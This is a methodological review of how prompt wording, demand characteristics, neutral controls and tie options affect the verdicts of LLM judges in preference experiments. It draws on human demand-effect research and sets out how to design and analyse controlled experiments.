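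Every judge sometimes gave the same answer to a question and its opposite. GPT-5 did so for 5.8% of texts on average across the four tasks, and the small Llama 3.2 1B for 66.3%. In one case, GPT-5 judged a response to a request for a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. Asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, it answered yes and cited specific design elements. Asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, it also answered yes, saying the description was generic.

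Random variation explains little of this, at least for GPT-5-mini. Its answers disagreed in 0.8% of cases when Hwang and colleagues ran the same prompt three times, compared with 5.7% when they reversed the question. Llama models also leaned toward answering yes, and OpenAI's models slightly toward no. A study that asks "Is this text original?" would therefore measure some of this lean along with any preference. Asking the judge to choose between two texts avoids the lean but introduces position bias.

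Reversing the scale changes even less of the meaning. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept all the criteria and changed only the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They then converted the scores back and compared them with the originals. To allow for random variation, they also ran the original prompt twice. On news summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score in both original runs 97.7% of the time, but its score after the reversal matched the original only 80.8% of the time. GPT-5.4 had a similar match rate after the reversal, 81.9%, but its two original runs agreed only 86.2% of the time, so the reversal itself had a much smaller effect. Agreement was lower after the reversal than between the original runs in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. The order of the options can matter too. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*,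 Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that judges favoured scores at particular positions in the list.

### Changing only the words

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested the effect of rewording alone. For example, one of its prompts asks whether a statement is "factually correct", and the paired prompt asks whether it is "accurate". The study gave 25 judges 880 items under two such wordings each, and also repeated each wording unchanged. The effect of rewording is the drop in a judge's agreement with itself when the wording changes, compared with when it stays the same. Llama 3 8B always gave a summary the same coherence score when the prompt was repeated, but did so only 66.8% of the time when the prompt was reworded, a drop of 33.2 percentage points.

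Few losses were that large. The average was 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses, so the researchers also ran an analysis that didn't treat them as independent evidence. In that analysis, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded two points, the smallest effect the researchers considered meaningful in practice.

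Much of the drop for coherence came from its five-point scale, where a slight change of opinion can change the score. When the researchers merged the scores into high and low, the drop shrank from 18.1 to 7.4 points. A choice between two texts also hides slight changes, so the low figure for preferences doesn't prove that the judges' opinions were steady.

Subtracting a judge's disagreement with itself can make a noisy judge look insensitive to wording. Running Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program instead of calling it directly lowered its agreement on coherence from 79.2% to 56.0% across wordings, and from 99.8% to 68.4% under the same wording. The estimated loss of agreement from rewording fell from 20.6 to 12.4 points, although the judge had become less consistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results from judges that repeat their own verdicts less than 90% of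 the time.

They also left out reversed questions like those Hwang and colleagues used. An earlier version of their benchmark had included one and mistakenly counted correct answers to it as disagreements. Nobody independently checked that the two wordings in each remaining pair require exactly the same judgment.

The two-template test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* suggests a larger effect, but from much less data. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases (2 of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 3 of 10 for GPT-4.1-mini). Chance probably accounts for one or two of these, because 20 trials under a single prompt gave the same majority as 50 trials about 97% of the time. One template also added step-by-step instructions, so the templates differed in slightly more than wording.

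### Why the effects differ so much

Part of the conflict comes from what the researchers counted. Individual verdicts can change in both directions and leave the win rate almost unchanged. When GPT judges compared the two idea generators in the study by Sternlicht and colleagues, a new prompt changed 13% to 25% of their verdicts but moved the win rate by at most 7 points. A preference experiment reports the win rate, so changes that cancel out distort its result less than an instruction that pushes every verdict the same way.

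An instruction may also have little effect because the judge would apply the criterion anyway. In support of this, Murugadoss and colleagues found that naming and defining fluency added nothing, while both helped with the unusual criteria for stories. A request to rate quality presumably already covers fluency. If so, a small difference between two prompts doesn't show that the judge ignores instructions, because the prompts may amount to the same instruction. Telling the judge to reward clumsy prose would better test whether it follows instructions. Bagaria and colleagues came closest to such a test by reversing the criteria, but their judge was too weak for the result to be conclusive.

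There is better evidence that an instruction has little effect unless it applies to something in the texts. Deleting the warnings about trivial combinations made all six novelty judges perform worse when one idea in each pair was machine-generated, but made little difference for most of them when people had written both. The two tests used the same judges and prompts and differed only in the less novel idea in each pair. Matched pairs in a preference experiment differ in exactly the trait that the instruction names, so instructions may have close to their strongest effect there.

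How close the answers are in quality should matter too, since the same shift in log-odds moves an evenly split judge by more percentage points than a nearly unanimous one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* deliberately used close answer pairs, and its second template raised inconsistency most on questions that were already borderline. The preference items in *JudgeSense* all had a clear majority of human votes behind one answer, and rewording had little effect on them. The two studies used different judges and prompts, so the comparison is loose. Closeness also can't explain GPT-5.4's reversal on novelty, because its verdicts were almost unanimous when the prompt mentioned reviewers, and a small shift should matter least in that case.

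The least tested explanation is how easily the judge can detect the trait. Difficulty detecting it could weaken the effect of an instruction or strengthen it. A judge can't reward a trait it can't detect, as the health answers suggest, but a judge that finds novelty hard to assess may also rely on any hint in the prompt, such as a mention of reviewers. Sternlicht and colleagues tried to make novelty easier to assess by adding abstracts of related papers. This raised the human idea's win rate by 10.7 points for two judges and had no significant effect on the other four. But they added the abstracts to only one version of the question, so the result doesn't show whether better-informed judges depend less on phrasing. Testing that would require pairs in which the trait is sometimes faint and sometimes obvious, each judged with and without the instruction.

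## What is known about instructions and hints in experiments on people?

Psychologists worried about this confound long before language models existed, and researchers have since measured it in more than 30,000 people. Most of the evidence concerns hints about what an experimenter hopes to find. A prompt that tells a judge to reward originality is more than a hint, so the human results don't transfer directly.

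### Orne's good subjects

Martin Orne of Harvard Medical School argued in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962) that people who volunteer for an experiment want it to succeed. They look for its purpose and try to be a "good subject", which usually means confirming the hypothesis. Orne named the sum of the cues that convey the hypothesis the "demand characteristics" of the experiment. These cues include campus rumours, the way the researcher recruits people, the laboratory, and the procedure. For example, a student who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the researcher expects a change.

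Orne's most famous evidence shows how obedient participants are. When acquaintances agreed to do an experimenter a favour and were then asked to do five push-ups, they typically asked "Why?", while those who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically asked "Where?" Orne's group also gave people about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each needing 224 additions, and told them to keep working. They were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Participants tended to continue for several hours even when a card told them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces.

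Orne acknowledged that these trials were informal, with three or four people in each group. They also tested explicit requests. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, a systematic review, points out that the original idea was instead about how participants respond to what they think the researcher implicitly wants.

A study of sensory deprivation is better evidence for that idea. Orne and Karl Scheibe left people for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, so there was no actual deprivation. One group signed release forms and had a red panic button. The other group, of ten people, had no button and were told they were controls. On 13 of 14 measures, the groups differed in the direction the researchers had predicted from the cues alone, but only six differences were significant even at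 a lenient 10% threshold.

Orne also had people who could not be hypnotised pretend that they were, and the pretenders fooled even well-trained hypnotists. If pretenders behave just like hypnotised people, cues could explain the behaviour of both groups. But Orne suspected that very obvious cues can backfire, because people who notice what the experimenter expects may lean the other way to try to be honest.

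### Bounding the effect by pushing both ways

Orne thought every experiment has demand characteristics. If so, a researcher can't remove them but may be able to estimate how large their effect could be. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, do this by openly pushing participants in both directions.

Take the dictator game, in which a participant decides how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. Let a be the average amount people would give if they had no wish to please the researcher. The researcher can't observe a, because the set-up may already hint at generosity. The method has three steps:

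1. Randomly assign some participants to read that the researcher expects them to give more than they normally would, and others to read that the researcher expects less.
2. Calculate the average gift in each group, a⁺ after the upward push and a⁻ after the downward one.
3. Assume that undisturbed behaviour lies between the two, so that a⁻ ≤ a ≤ a⁺.

The two averages are the bounds. The method can also bound the effect of a treatment, such as paying people for their effort. Pushing the paid group toward less effort and the unpaid group toward more gives the lower bound, and reversing the pushes gives the upper bound.

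This relies on two assumptions. Monotonicity means that a push never moves behaviour, on average, in the opposite direction. Bounding means that a lies between the two results, which requires each push to be at least as strong as any cue already in the experiment. De Quidt and colleagues derive this condition from a model of what participants believe. In a slightly simplified notation, c is the existing cue and t is the push. Both run from −1 to 1, with positive values pointing toward a higher action. The participant's belief about what the experimenter wants is then

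E = (c + t) / (1 + c · t)

When E is +1, the participant is certain that the experimenter wants more. At −1 the participant is certain that the experimenter wants less, and at 0 the participant acts naturally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the set-up contains a cue toward generosity of c = 0.3. A downward push of t = −0.2 leaves E at 0.11, so people still give more than they naturally would and the lower bound is too high. With t = −0.5, E falls to −0.24 and the bound holds. A stronger push is safer but gives wider bounds, so the ideal push is just strong enough to outweigh the existing cue.

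De Quidt and colleagues used a weak and a strong treatment. The weak treatment began "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will" and then named an action, such as investing more (or less) than they normally would. This wording avoided deception, since the researchers did expect each group to do what its sentence described. The strong treatment began "You will do us a favor if you" and named the action in the same way.

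About 19,000 people took part in seven online experiments, roughly 16,000 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks. The experiments used 11 tasks: the dictator game, an investment game with known odds and one with unknown odds, a choice between earlier and later payments, both roles in the trust game, both roles in the ultimatum game, a lying game, and a key-pressing task with and without performance pay. The table gives results in standard deviations, a measure of how much choices vary between people.

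| | Weak treatment | Strong treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between the bounds | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| Range across tasks | about 0 to 0.29 | 0.23 to 1.06 |
| Bounds on the effect of performance pay on effort | 0.67 to 0.75 | 0.23 to 1.21 |

The often-quoted figure of 0.13 applies only to people who were told what the researchers expected. Asking participants for a favour shifted their responses more than four times as much, yet the two treatments had similar effects on what participants later thought the hypothesis was. The favour wording may have worked because it made a request, although the question about the hypothesis had only two possible answers and couldn't show how certain participants were.

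Monotonicity largely held. In a version where people played twice, the second time with a strong push, about 65% moved with the push, 30% didn't move and 5% moved against it. Nobody can test Bounding directly, because a is unobservable. As a rough check, de Quidt and colleagues looked at five earlier dictator-game studies that varied anonymity or the presence of a foreigner. Those changes reduced giving by about 21% on average, compared with a 17% difference between the two weak pushes and 42% between the two strong ones. The weak pushes may therefore be slightly too weak for some designs, though anonymity could also affect generosity directly.

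### How much hints move people

Later experiments have mostly found small effects or none. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political-science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis. In one, people chose between news items from different outlets. Some read only a hint that the study was about outlets, while others read that it tested whether people prefer outlets friendly to their party. Elsewhere, they gave different groups opposite predictions. None of this information moved the results towards the stated hypothesis.

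Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On MTurk, the bonus increased one treatment effect by 14 percentage points and another by five, though the second increase was only borderline significant. The bonus had no detectable effect in samples from the survey company Qualtrics, or on average across all the experiments.

Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, ran preregistered studies with 2,252 people in total. One repeated the dictator game with the weak wording. In the group that read a prediction of higher giving, 57% thought the hypothesis was that people would give a large share, compared with 14% of the control group and 7% of the group that read the opposite prediction. But the groups' average gifts out of a dollar were 35,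 32 and 31 cents respectively, and did not differ significantly. A moral dilemma and an exercise meant to change attitudes to a group gave similar results. Woodley and colleagues conclude that demand effects above 0.2 standard deviations are unlikely in studies like these.

Even the strong wording may have less effect than the original figures suggest. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, used it on 236 students and about 1,500 online participants to test whether a dishonest researcher could manufacture results with it. The wording moved choices by about 0.1 standard deviations in each direction, so the bounds were about 0.2 apart rather than 0.6. Using it to push two conditions in opposite directions never removed or reversed an established difference. For example, students' donations brought a food bank $8.62 more when the researchers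 matched them, and still $6.20 more when the wording pushed against that difference. However, in the larger online samples, opposite pushes produced a significant difference where earlier research had found none, so a hint too small to reverse a real preference could still create the appearance of a slight one.

In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review this literature and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects, and that researchers can bound the effects when doubts remain. All three had co-written studies that the review covers, though Mummolo and Peterson reached a similar view independently.

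The main evidence for larger effects is a meta-analysis by Coles and colleagues, *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, which combines 252 effects from 52 studies. The average shift was 0.21 standard deviations toward the hypothesis, but the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a shift of 0.89 toward it to 0.46 away from it. According to Woodley and colleagues, most of the studies tested students in person, and the online ones found smaller effects. The possibility of a shift away from the hypothesis fits Orne's suspicion about backfiring. Participants' attitudes probably also explain some of the variation. *The good-subject effect* (2008) found that participants tended to confirm the hypothesis, but that this depended on how they felt about the experiment or experimenter.

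Small average effects in online experiments are also weak evidence about experiments with higher stakes. According to a World Bank blog post, de Quidt and colleagues' participants were often deciding over a dollar or less and never met the researchers. People who have received a large grant and hope for another have more reason to give the answers officials want.

### What carries over to language models

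Hints may have little effect on people partly because many people don't take them in. Many of Mummolo and Peterson's respondents couldn't pick out the hypothesis a few minutes after reading it. A language model processes its whole prompt, and developers train it to follow the prompt.

Among Sternlicht and colleagues' novelty judges, the sentence about reviewers' verdicts moved GPT-5.4's answers by about 1.7 standard deviations and GPT-5.2's by 0.23, under the conversion that Woodley and colleagues use for yes-or-no answers. The comparison with people is rough, since the sentence may have changed the question and each figure describes a single model. But it gives little reason to assume that 0.13 is typical of judges.

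Strong responses to instructions would make the bounding method less useful. The invented judge of ornate prose picks the ornate text 58% of the time under a neutral prompt and 80% when told to reward it. If an equally strong instruction to penalize it lowers the rate to 32%, the bounds are 32% and 80%. The true figure lies between them, but so does 50%, so the bounds don't show whether the judge likes or dislikes ornate prose. Weaker instructions might give usable bounds for a model judge, provided they still outweigh any hints in the rest of the prompt.

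Some attempts to sway models work only within limits. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) told six models that others had agreed on a particular answer. All six moved toward the made-up consensus, but almost never when the consensus word was far in meaning from their own answer. A judge might similarly resist being swayed toward a text it would otherwise clearly reject.

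Monotonicity is also less certain for models than for people. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested language models on classic psychological effects and found that a one-sentence persona could remove, weaken or reverse an effect, depending on the effect. A researcher who wants to bound a judge's preference therefore has to check that each push moves that judge in the intended direction.

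The same paper raises a problem that resembles Orne's pretenders. Language models' training data includes descriptions of famous experiments and their results. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, several people working for the experimenter gave the same wrong answer aloud before the real participant answered. A model that gives the group's answer may be conforming, or it may have recognised the experiment and produced the expected result. This concern also applies to judges, because a model may infer what a grader wants.

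### Blind prompts and unstated facts

The bounding method assumes that a push changes only what participants believe about the experimenter's wishes and leaves the task the same. With a language model, changing one part of a prompt can also change what the model assumes about everything the prompt leaves out.

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, show this with simulated shoppers. They set 11 prices for each of 40 grocery products, from zero to twice the regular price. At each price, they asked GPT-4o mini 50 times whether it would buy the product. They gave a single price in each prompt and didn't mention that they were varying it, as is standard in experiments on people.

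About 1,000 people who answered similar questions bought less as the price rose. The model's purchases rose with price at first and then fell, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero. To find the model's implicit assumptions, they had it fill in facts that the prompt hadn't given. At higher prices, it filled in higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for the competing product, and a later expiry date. The model therefore changed the shopper's past along with the price, which can't happen with real shoppers because they made their last purchase before the researcher showed them a price.

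Gui and Toubia describe such prompts as ambiguous. "The product is priced at $5" could introduce a question about what happens when a researcher sets the price to $5, or about shops that happen to charge $5. These questions have different answers because, in ordinary data, a high price often goes with an expensive shop or a better product. If a researcher uses the same prompt for both, any model that answers one correctly must get the other wrong, so better models alone can't solve the problem.

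Stating the missing facts to fix this can create a new distortion. When Gui and Toubia fixed the competing product's price in a Coca-Cola example, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. Real shoppers often give such comparisons little attention. In another test, the researchers increased the number of facts about each simulated person from 14 to 30, and the predictions became more accurate, then less accurate.

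Their remedy is to tell the model about the design. The revised prompt says that the price is drawn at random from a given range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation. This reduced the error for every model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between predicted and actual purchase rates fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still very large. Training the model on people's answers for other types of product helped much more, reducing the gap to 13 points when the training and test prompts were both blind, and to 11 when both described the design.

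The comparison between prompts is also confounded by a change in the model's role. The model is a customer in the blind prompt and "an expert in predicting customer behavior" in the revised one, so some of the improvement could come from the new role. A version that changed only the description of the design would separate the effect of the description from that of the role.

In a preference experiment, telling the judge that the researcher varied ornateness at random would give it less reason to guess why one text is ornate, but naming the trait would create a demand characteristic. The pricing prompt limits this problem by describing how the researchers set the price without stating the effect they expected. A judge prompt could instead state where the texts come from and who will read them, in the same words in every condition. The Coca-Cola example suggests adding such facts sparingly,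 because the judge may start to base its verdict on them.

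## What makes a judge prompt neutral?

To measure a judge's uninstructed preferences, a researcher needs a prompt that doesn't push the verdict either way. In a study of ornate prose, the prompt could leave ornateness out, state that the judge has no preference about it, or order the judge to ignore it. All three sound neutral, but they lead to different measurements.

A prompt that leaves the trait out gives log-odds of b, the emergent preference. A sentence about the trait adds a term of its own, n:

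log(p / (1 − p)) = b + n

The researcher observes only the sum of b, the judge's uninstructed preference for ornate text, and n, the effect of the prompt. If an instruction to ignore ornateness works perfectly, n equals −b and the judge picks the ornate text half the time, whatever the value of b. If the instruction has no effect, n is zero, and if it backfires, n has the same sign as b.

| Control | Example | What the win rate shows |
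|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Which passage do you prefer?" | What the judge prefers when nothing asks for the trait |
| Stated neutrality | "You have no preference between ornate and plain prose." | Whether the judge can act as if it were indifferent |
| Order to ignore | "Ignore how ornate the prose is." | Whether the judge can suppress a preference on request |

A strictly neutral prompt asks for a choice without naming or hinting at the trait. Even such a prompt is neutral only to a degree, because every prompt has some wording and layout that could affect the choice.

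### Why stated neutrality often fails

*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of silence with stated neutrality, though it used simulated users rather than judges. The researchers gave a model a short description of a person and asked which of two options that person would choose. They then reversed one attribute in the description, such as attitude to risk, and checked whether an unrelated choice, such as phone case colour, changed.

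The researchers call each test case a "world", which consists of a question with two options and a hidden rule that determines the right answer. In the unrelated questions, the rule gives the reversed attribute no weight, so an attitude to risk should not affect the phone case. The researchers made the main test's 477 worlds by combining only 40 different questions with randomly drawn rules. Since the model never sees the rule, worlds that share a question are close to repeats.

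In the phone-case world, one case is "a strong tangerine" and the other "a washed pewter". The description always includes the person's attitude to risk, and the three conditions differ in what it adds about colour:

- The bare prompt adds nothing.
- The directional prompt adds a preference, such as "The user strongly prefers muted, understated finishes."
- The neutral prompt adds "The user has no consistent leaning in colour saturation."

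A world counted as shifting if reversing the attitude to risk changed the probability of a choice by more than 15 percentage points. Neutrality didn't require an even split, so a person with no colour preference could take the tangerine case every time, as long as their attitude to risk didn't affect the choice.

With a stated preference, at most 3.6% of worlds shifted in any of the five models, compared with 37.7% (Qwen2.5-32B) to 76.3% (Gemma-2-27B) with stated neutrality. The prompts for four of the models also called the description relevant to the question, which could have encouraged the shifts. But without any added instruction, 45% to 72% of worlds still shifted. The results are similar when counting questions instead of worlds, with 20 to 34 of the 40 questions shifting on average.

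The models mostly interpreted the neutral sentence correctly. On 160 newly written questions, Ren and colleagues also asked the models what the description said about the person's preference. In 515 of 800 cases, a model reported the neutrality with at least 90% accuracy, but its choice still shifted. So asking a judge whether it understands that it should be neutral is a poor check on its verdicts.

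Stated preferences worked so much better because they outweighed every other influence on the choice. On the colour questions, a stated preference moved the log-odds by 6 to 37, depending on the model. If reversing the attitude to risk changes the log-odds by 3, the probability of choosing the tangerine case goes from 18% to 82% around an even split, but only from 98.9% to 99.9% around log-odds of 6. In the experiment, the change in log-odds also shrank. A statement of neutrality usually has no such effect, so the model's association between risk and vivid colours still affects the choice. When the bare and neutral prompts both produced a large shift, the shifts were in the same direction in 1,237 of 1,240 cases.

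Ren and colleagues also blocked the models from referring back to the attitude to risk while comparing the options. This reduced the unwanted shifts by 72% to 88%, but it also nearly eliminated the effect of risk attitudes on choices about risk. The models seem to use the same pathway for both, which would explain why a sentence in the prompt can't easily prevent the unwanted shifts without also weakening the intended effect.

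How often the models shifted depended on the attributes. All five shifted on all 40 new questions about vivid and muted colours, but on choices between equally intense reds and blues, OLMo-2-32B shifted on none and Gemma-2-27B on 39. These figures don't apply directly to judges, because judge prompts usually don't describe anyone. The closest case is a judge prompt that includes a role or an audience, like the description of blog readers that seemed to change how Opus scored essays. Adding "you have no preference about style" to such a prompt might well leave the role's influence in place, so deleting the role is safer.

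### Telling the judge to ignore the trait

Telling a judge to ignore a trait can completely remove its preference for that trait. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also displayed citations. When the prompt only asked for the better answer and allowed ties, GPT-5.5 picked the cited version in 85.8% of comparisons on one set of questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 50.9%. Under the strictest prompt to discount citations, both models called a tie every time. A researcher who used that prompt as a neutral baseline would have concluded that neither model prefers cited answers.

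The strict prompt also removed preferences that the judges should have kept. In another set of pairs, both answers were correct but the uncited one had more complete reasoning. GPT-5.5 picked it every time under the plain prompt but only 2% of the time under the strict one, which required a tie whenever the final answers were equally correct. A milder prompt told judges to disregard citation formatting but allowed them to use complete reasoning as a tiebreaker. Claude still picked the better answer only 71.5% of the time and called the rest ties. Telling a judge to ignore one trait can apparently make it disregard related traits too.

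Such instructions have achieved little elsewhere. Ren and colleagues had models choose between a volatile and a stable investment fund for people with different attitudes to risk, and mentioned brochure colours that the prompt described as random. Attitude to risk changed the choice by 95 percentage points when the volatile fund had the vivid brochure and by 70 when the stable fund had it. Large gaps remained when the prompt told the models to ignore the colours. In a separate test with GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, the researchers described a disposition such as a taste for risk and added "Do not let this disposition affect unrelated interface, style, wording" and similar choices. This instruction contained the disposition's influence in 5 of 31 cases. An instruction that limited the disposition's scope and also named a default, "ordinary, understated, mainstream preferences", did so in 23. But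 such a default is itself a preference, and in a study of style it would be an instruction to favour plain texts.

Telling a judge to ignore a bias can strengthen it. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey, of the Collective Intelligence Project, tested a prompt that told judges to "avoid any position biases". When the options were labelled (A) and (B), judges given the warning picked the second option more often, by over 5 percentage points. The effect varied with other labels, and in one previously more balanced set-up, judges given such a warning chose option A only 26.6% of the time. The essay gives no sample sizes. The judges may have taken "position bias" to mean favouring the first option and so leaned further toward the second, but Padolsey did not test this.

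### How naming the trait contaminates a control

Stating neutrality about ornateness and telling the judge to ignore it both have a problem, because they put the word "ornate" in the prompt. In a matched pair, that word describes exactly how the two texts differ. It may also have unintended effects.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, gave small models the same kind of animal-loving system prompt that Magistrali and colleagues used, then had them score lists of numbers and of invented words by probability. Each animal gave its judge a slight lean toward larger or smaller numbers, unrelated to the real animal's size. When they changed "You love" to "You hate" in the prompt, the lean largely remained. They conclude that its direction came mostly from the presence of the animal's name in the prompt rather than from the attitude toward the animal.

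Kim and Choi then used the same words in both prompts and changed only which animal the judge was told to like and which to dislike. One judge's prompt read "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." and the other's swapped the verbs. Their measure of how strongly the scores reflected the animal fell to at most a fifth of what it had been with single-animal prompts, and much of what remained depended on the exact wording.

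These scores are log-probabilities from small models, and Magistrali and colleagues' results suggest that such scores may not match a judge's votes. But if votes behave similarly, the difference between a run that rewards ornateness and a run that never mentions it includes the effects of both the word and the instruction. Adding "ignore ornateness" to the second run would not solve this, because the baseline would then also contain the word's effect and no longer measure b.

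### Identical texts

A judge has no reason to prefer one of two copies of the same text, so any consistent winner must come from the position, the labels or something else in the set-up. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) call such verdicts "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. They paired each of 102 answers with itself and allowed ties. Two Qwen models called a tie every time, both under a plain prompt and a strict one that asked for a winner only if it had "a material quality advantage". OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b named a winner for two pairs under the plain prompt and for none under the strict one. Zero false preferences in 102 pairs is still compatible with a true rate as high as 2.9%.

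Blank texts are a misleading substitute for ordinary ones. In an earlier experiment, Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts but picked a winner in all 40 pairs of empty texts and all 40 pairs containing only spaces. Pooling these results gives a false preference rate of 67%, even though the rate for ordinary texts was zero.

A judge that passes tests on identical texts can still pick a winner between texts that say the same thing in different words. Usami and colleagues wrote 60 pairs in which both texts met the same items on a checklist. Llama-3.1-8B named a winner in every comparison, and for 58 pairs it picked the same position in both orders. Qwen2.5-14B named a winner 99% of the time, and for 27 pairs it picked the same text in both orders. Those 27 pairs matter most for a preference experiment because they may reflect a stable preference for some feature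 of the wording, which tests on identical texts can't reveal.

Comparing identical texts also can't show whether a prompt hints at the trait being studied. Usami and colleagues call their plain prompt neutral, but it tells the judge to consider "completeness", which hints that longer answers are better. Two copies of an answer are equally complete, so the hint can't affect the judge's choice between them. A prompt that told the judge to reward ornate prose would pass the test for the same reason.

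### What a tie option changes

When two texts differ, a tie option sets a threshold that a preference must exceed to count. The strict prompt in Usami and colleagues' main test raised that threshold. Under this prompt, Qwen2.5-32B's ties rose from 1 to 67 in 204 comparisons of good answers with worse ones. Its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16, but its correct choices also fell, from 168 to 120.

Judges vary widely in how often they call a tie. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 called a tie in 3.9% of pairs. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that four judges treated an unacceptable passage as equal to the best one in nearly a third of cases. Human tie rates fall in between. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% between two chatbots, and 21.1% when the chatbots were closely matched.

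Removing the tie option produces winners even when the judge scores the answers almost equally. The two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* picked winners between answers whose separate scores differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. Such choices aren't always arbitrary. When GPT-5 gave two answers the same score but the study's reference standard ranked one higher, comparing them directly nearly always produced a winner, and that winner matched the standard 78.5% of the time. A forced choice can therefore detect a weak preference that a tie option would hide, but it also adds noise.

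An even split of forced choices doesn't prove indifference either. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports 929 pairs on which a Qwen judge's votes divided evenly between the two answers. In 905 of them, the judge had voted for whichever answer was first. When each answer appears first equally often, a judge that always chooses by position produces a win rate of exactly 50%, so researchers should report how often the same text wins in both orders as well as the win rate.

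### Choosing and testing neutral wordings

Here is an invented judge prompt for a study of ornate prose:

> You are a literary editor with a fine ear for language. Choose the passage that brings the scene to life. Do not favour a passage just because it is ornate. Answer A or B.

The role hints that style matters, ornate prose can more easily "bring the scene to life", and the warning names the trait while pushing the other way. Deleting only the warning could make the prompt less neutral, as happened when Sternlicht and colleagues deleted the warnings from their novelty prompt. The repair is to delete all three:

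> Here are two passages. Which one do you prefer? Answer A or B.

This is still only one wording, and "prefer" may not produce the same verdicts as "better". Ren and colleagues tried four ways of stating neutrality about colour on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, and the average shift in its choices ranged from 62 to 90 percentage points. A researcher should therefore test several wordings:

1. Draft eight or ten prompts that ask for a choice in different words, such as "Which is better?" or "Which would you rather read?", with the same answer format.
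2. Show each prompt, without any texts, to readers who don't know the hypothesis. Ask them which of ten listed traits the study is about.
3. Discard the prompts that give the trait away.
4. Run the remaining prompts on identical pairs made from the experiment's own texts, once with a tie option and once without.
5. Run the experiment with every prompt that is left, and report all the win rates.

Readers do not guess the trait at random. Some of Woodley and colleagues' control group guessed the hypothesis with no hint, and readers of a judge prompt may suspect length or clarity whatever it says. If five of 20 readers picked the true trait from a list of ten, that would not by itself show that the prompt gave it away, even though random guessing would average two correct answers and produce five or more only about 4% of the time. It is better to compare each prompt with a bare one, such as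 "A or B?", and discard those for which noticeably more readers name the true trait.

The readers can catch only hints that people notice. They would not have guessed that an animal's name makes a model favor larger numbers. On pairs of identical items, each prompt should produce about as many votes for the first copy as for the second, or almost only ties if ties are allowed. A prompt that fails this test may still be usable if the orders are balanced, but the researcher should report the failure, because a strong pull toward one position can hide a preference for the trait.

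If five prompts survive and the ornate text wins 54%, 57%, 58%, 61% and 66% of comparisons (invented numbers), the researcher should report the median of 58% and the full range, since reporting only the 66% would exaggerate the preference. With 200 independent verdicts per prompt, five prompts with the same true win rate would typically spread over about 8 points by chance, so differences in wording may not explain the whole 12-point range. If the lowest figure were clearly below 50%, the direction of the preference would depend on how the researcher asked the question.

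## How should the controlled experiment be designed and analysed?

A win rate near 50% under a neutral prompt may mean that the judge has no preference about the trait, cannot detect it, or favours one position so strongly that it hardly compares the texts. A rate well above 50% is also ambiguous, because the texts may differ in something besides the trait. A controlled experiment therefore runs the same pairs under several prompts and adds checks that each test one rival explanation.

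### Preparing the pairs

Suppose the trait is again ornate prose. The researcher collects 400 plain passages and has a model write an ornate version of each, with the same events in the same order and at about the same length. This matching rules out the possibility that the judge picked the ornate text because it was longer or had more content.

Someone then has to read the pairs, because automatic generation can fail without warning. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a set of true and false answers in Turkish and English. The same length limit applied to both the judges' replies and the generated texts, and it cut one model's false answers to a few words. These damaged items produced a statistically robust 32-point difference between the languages. Generating more pairs the same way would only have made the difference look more certain.

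Every prompt should get the same pairs. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) looked at whether the wording of an instruction changed racial bias in models' decisions about applications. An apparent effect of wording came from differences in the mix of applications, and it vanished when the analysis used only applications common to all the wordings (−0.01 rating points, interval −0.07 to +0.06).

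Before the main run, the researcher checks that the judge can detect the trait by asking it "Which passage is more ornate?" in separate calls. If the judge gets 97% of the pairs right, a win rate near 50% under the neutral prompt can't be due to a failure to detect ornateness. If it gets 60% right, the neutral result is weak evidence about its preferences.

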